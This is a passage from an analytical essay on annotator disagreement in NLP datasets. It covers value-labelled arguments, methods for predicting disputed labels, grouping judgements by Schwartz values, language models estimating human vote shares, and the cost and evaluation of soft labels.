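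It is less obvious who should sit on a jury for values. People whom a comment attacks have a special claim to say whether it is hurtful, but nobody has such a claim over whether a speech appeals to tradition, though some people can recognise the appeal more easily. For an argument from the Nahj al-Balagha, a sensible jury would include readers who know Islamic teaching. But the program can only include people whose labels it has, and the annotators of the value dataset all had Western backgrounds.

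### Predicting which arguments people will dispute

Sometimes it is enough to know that an argument will divide people. Homayounirad and colleagues tried to predict this from the individual votes behind the 2023 argument dataset. They chose the eight most frequent categories, including achievement, personal security and caring, and the four of the 39 annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common.

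In the indirect approach, a program predicts each annotator's labels and flags a category as disputed if the predictions differ. In the direct approach, a program learns from examples already marked as disputed or undisputed, without considering which annotator chose which label. The researchers used BERT and the larger Llama 3.1.

| Method | F1 for finding disputes |
|---|---|
| Indirect: a separate BERT for each annotator | 0.36 |
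| Indirect: a shared BERT with an output for each annotator | 0.25 |
| Indirect: one BERT that receives the annotator's ID | 0.32 |
| Indirect: one Llama that receives the annotator's ID | 0.30 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Direct: BERT, with three ways of training | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Direct: Llama | 0.80 |

The indirect approach is fragile because a mistake about any one of the four annotators can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. If Alice says yes and Bob says no, but their models predict no for both, the approach misses the disagreement. The separate models found only 28 to 51 percent of the arguments that their annotators had labelled "caring".

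The comparison that makes the indirect methods look worse than chance is probably unfair. A random guesser's precision equals the share of disputed cases in the test. Here it was between 0.51 and 0.55 for every category, so about half the cases must have been disputed. This is expected with balanced data. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for the direct methods by adding paraphrases of the less common type of argument, but they could not do this for the indirect methods. If annotators disputed only a quarter of the unbalanced cases, random guessing would score 0.33, about the same as the indirect methods. The indirect scores were also higher for categories that annotators disputed more often, as a random guesser's would be. The indirect methods may therefore be no worse than guessing, though nothing suggests they are much better.

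Balanced data would raise the direct methods' scores too. If the best program was tested on balanced data, its F1 of 0.80 would fall to roughly 0.68 on data where a quarter of the cases are disputed, which would still be well above chance.

The larger problem is that the program also learns from careless mistakes, which the study counts as disputes. If four annotators understand every argument identically but each makes careless mistakes on 3 percent of their answers, they will still differ on about 11 percent of cases.

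Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree about achievement because it is tied to personal goals, while universalism is based on more widely shared principles. Their own agreement figures do not fit this explanation well, since annotators also reached only fair agreement on concern for others, a form of universalism.

A flag can be useful even if it does not reveal the cause of a dispute. The researchers propose using it to request more annotations, or to prompt the moderator of a public debate to ask people what they mean. If a labeling mistake caused the dispute, a few more annotations will probably show that.

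### Grouping judgements by value

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group judgements by the values behind them instead of grouping people. One of their cases is whether to wake a boyfriend who sleeps too long. A judgement based on care supports waking him, while one based on autonomy opposes it. Given the case and a value, their program predicts the judgement. The groups can be based on written reasons, Schwartz's ten values or, as a rough substitute, annotators' demographic details.

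The training penalises the program if its probabilities are unreliable for any group. When it gives judgements a 70 percent chance of being supportive, about 70 percent of them should be, whether they rest on tradition or on self-direction. Parappan and Henao measure this with a slope that is 1 when the probabilities are right and lower when they are too extreme. With Schwartz's values, the average slope was 0.98, compared with 0.42 for a model trained on majority labels. The value groups carry information, because random groups made the predictions much worse in another part of the data. But the comparison with the majority model favours the new program, since only the new program is given the value behind the judgement it has to predict.

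Parappan and Henao also report that grouping by Schwartz's values removes 87 to 99 percent of the disagreement about a case. Much of this reduction may come simply from splitting people up, because when two people who disagree are each put in a separate group, neither group contains any disagreement. The data has only about seven judgements per case, spread over ten values. In another dataset, 60 raters judged each conversation with a chatbot. Dividing them by gender removed 2 percent of the disagreement, and dividing them by five characteristics together removed 51 percent. But those five characteristics allow 120 combinations, so many raters would be alone in theirs. Random groups of the same sizes would show how much disagreement disappears from splitting alone.

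The method also needs value labels to start with. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned Schwartz's values, and ten psychologists accepted 95 percent of a sample of 3,000. They saw each proposed value and marked it right or wrong, which is easier than choosing one independently. The method may help explain why people disagree about waking the boyfriend, but it assumes that somebody can say which value each judgement expresses.

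### Can a language model guess the split?

Collecting many votes would matter less if language models could predict them. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models the original annotation guidelines and asked them to predict how people had voted on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Asking a model to state the share of people who voted yes nearly always worked better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers.

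Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. On texts that had closely divided the annotators, the reasoning models predicted the true shares more accurately in only 18 percent of comparisons. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions in 70 percent of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one correct answer makes models miss other defensible answers.

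But that test favours models that give middling answers. On every text in it, at least a third of the annotators were in the minority, so a program that always predicted an even split would never be wrong by more than 17 points. On randomly chosen texts, the reasoning models came nearer to the true shares in 62 percent of comparisons, and the two types did not differ significantly in how well they identified the texts that divide people. The reasoning models may just predict close votes less often. All of these models are also well over a year old, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

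Ni and colleagues measured how well models spot divisive texts by correlating the variance of the predicted votes with that of the real ones. Variance alone can be misleading because it is the same whether 20 or 80 percent of the votes are yes. A model that predicts 80 percent yes when the real share is 20 percent gets the amount of disagreement right but the majority's opinion wrong, so they also report the distance between the predicted and real shares.

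### What a reliable share costs

A soft label estimates how a larger group of readers would vote. If a share *p* of that group would say yes, the standard error of an estimate from *n* randomly chosen annotators is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when the group is evenly split. The last column below uses the 36 cents that Kiesel and colleagues paid a worker per argument.

| Votes per argument | Standard error at an even split | Pay per argument |
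|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | $1.08 |
| 5 | 0.22 | $1.80 |
| 25 | 0.10 | $9.00 |
| 100 | 0.05 | $36.00 |

If an argument splits readers evenly, three votes on it will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) warned that researchers often miss disagreement because they ask too few people. Collecting a hundred votes on each of the 5,270 arguments in the 2022 dataset would cost about $190,000 instead of $5,700, but the smaller sum would pay for a hundred votes on about 158 arguments.

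Researchers could therefore use more annotators on fewer texts, but the right balance depends on the purpose. A program can learn from texts with only a few votes each because it pools what similar texts have in common. A hundred similar arguments with three votes each supply 300 votes on roughly the same question. Testing whether the program can predict how readers divide over one particular argument requires many votes on that argument. Researchers could collect three votes for each training argument and a hundred for each of a few hundred test arguments. They would have to choose the test arguments deliberately, since 158 random ones might not include any that appeal to a rare value. Plank considers the balance between more texts and more annotators an open problem.

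### Mistakes, missing people and decisions

Even a hundred votes would not show why people disagree. A share of 0.6 looks the same whether the dissenters had a good reason or misread the question. Most of Romney and colleagues' students got the *Spartacus* question wrong. A soft label would show that some students disagreed with the majority, but not that they were right.

Perspectivists can reply that they never meant to protect mistakes, and a second look and written reasons can expose many of them. Plank urges researchers to publish such reasons with the individual votes, how long each answer took, and whether the annotator felt unsure.

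Treating disagreement as valuable can also become an excuse for a vague question. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) had students judge whether pictures of skin showed no hair, some or a lot. Many students asked for clearer guidelines, which Raumanns and colleagues took as a sign that the students had not yet understood disagreement as a feature of the data. But their request was reasonable, because a rule that "some" means hair on up to a quarter of the skin would probably have removed much of the disagreement without suppressing anyone's perspective.

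The share of annotators who choose a label also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 90 percent of readers who know Islamic teaching see religious faith in a saying about charity, and 20 percent of other readers do. If a tenth of the annotators know the teaching, the soft label will be about 0.27. If half of them do, it will be 0.55. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority votes typically default to a Western, white and male perspective. Keeping every vote shows the views of a minority on the panel, but not those of people who aren't on it. Researchers can at least describe the panel and publish the shares for each group that is large enough.

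For decisions that need a single answer, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest predicting the individual votes first and merging them only when the purpose is known. A search engine might show an argument under "equality" if a third of readers would see an appeal to equality in it, because an irrelevant result does little harm. A historian counting unmistakable appeals might require 90 percent. If the task is to apply a written guide, as it was for the Joint Research Centre's experts, neither cut-off is appropriate, because the correct label is the one that follows from the guide.

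Plank found that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still tested their methods against single labels. If three of five annotators see humility in a post, a program that predicts 55 percent and one that predicts 99 percent both match the majority, but their Manhattan distances from the annotators' split are 0.10 and 0.78. Reporting several scores would show this difference. F1 on the arguments where annotators agreed would test whether a program recognises clear appeals to a value, and Manhattan distance on the disputed ones would test how well it predicts the split among readers. The 2023 dataset's three votes per argument are enough for a rough version of the F1 score, but too few to measure the distance reliably on any single argument.
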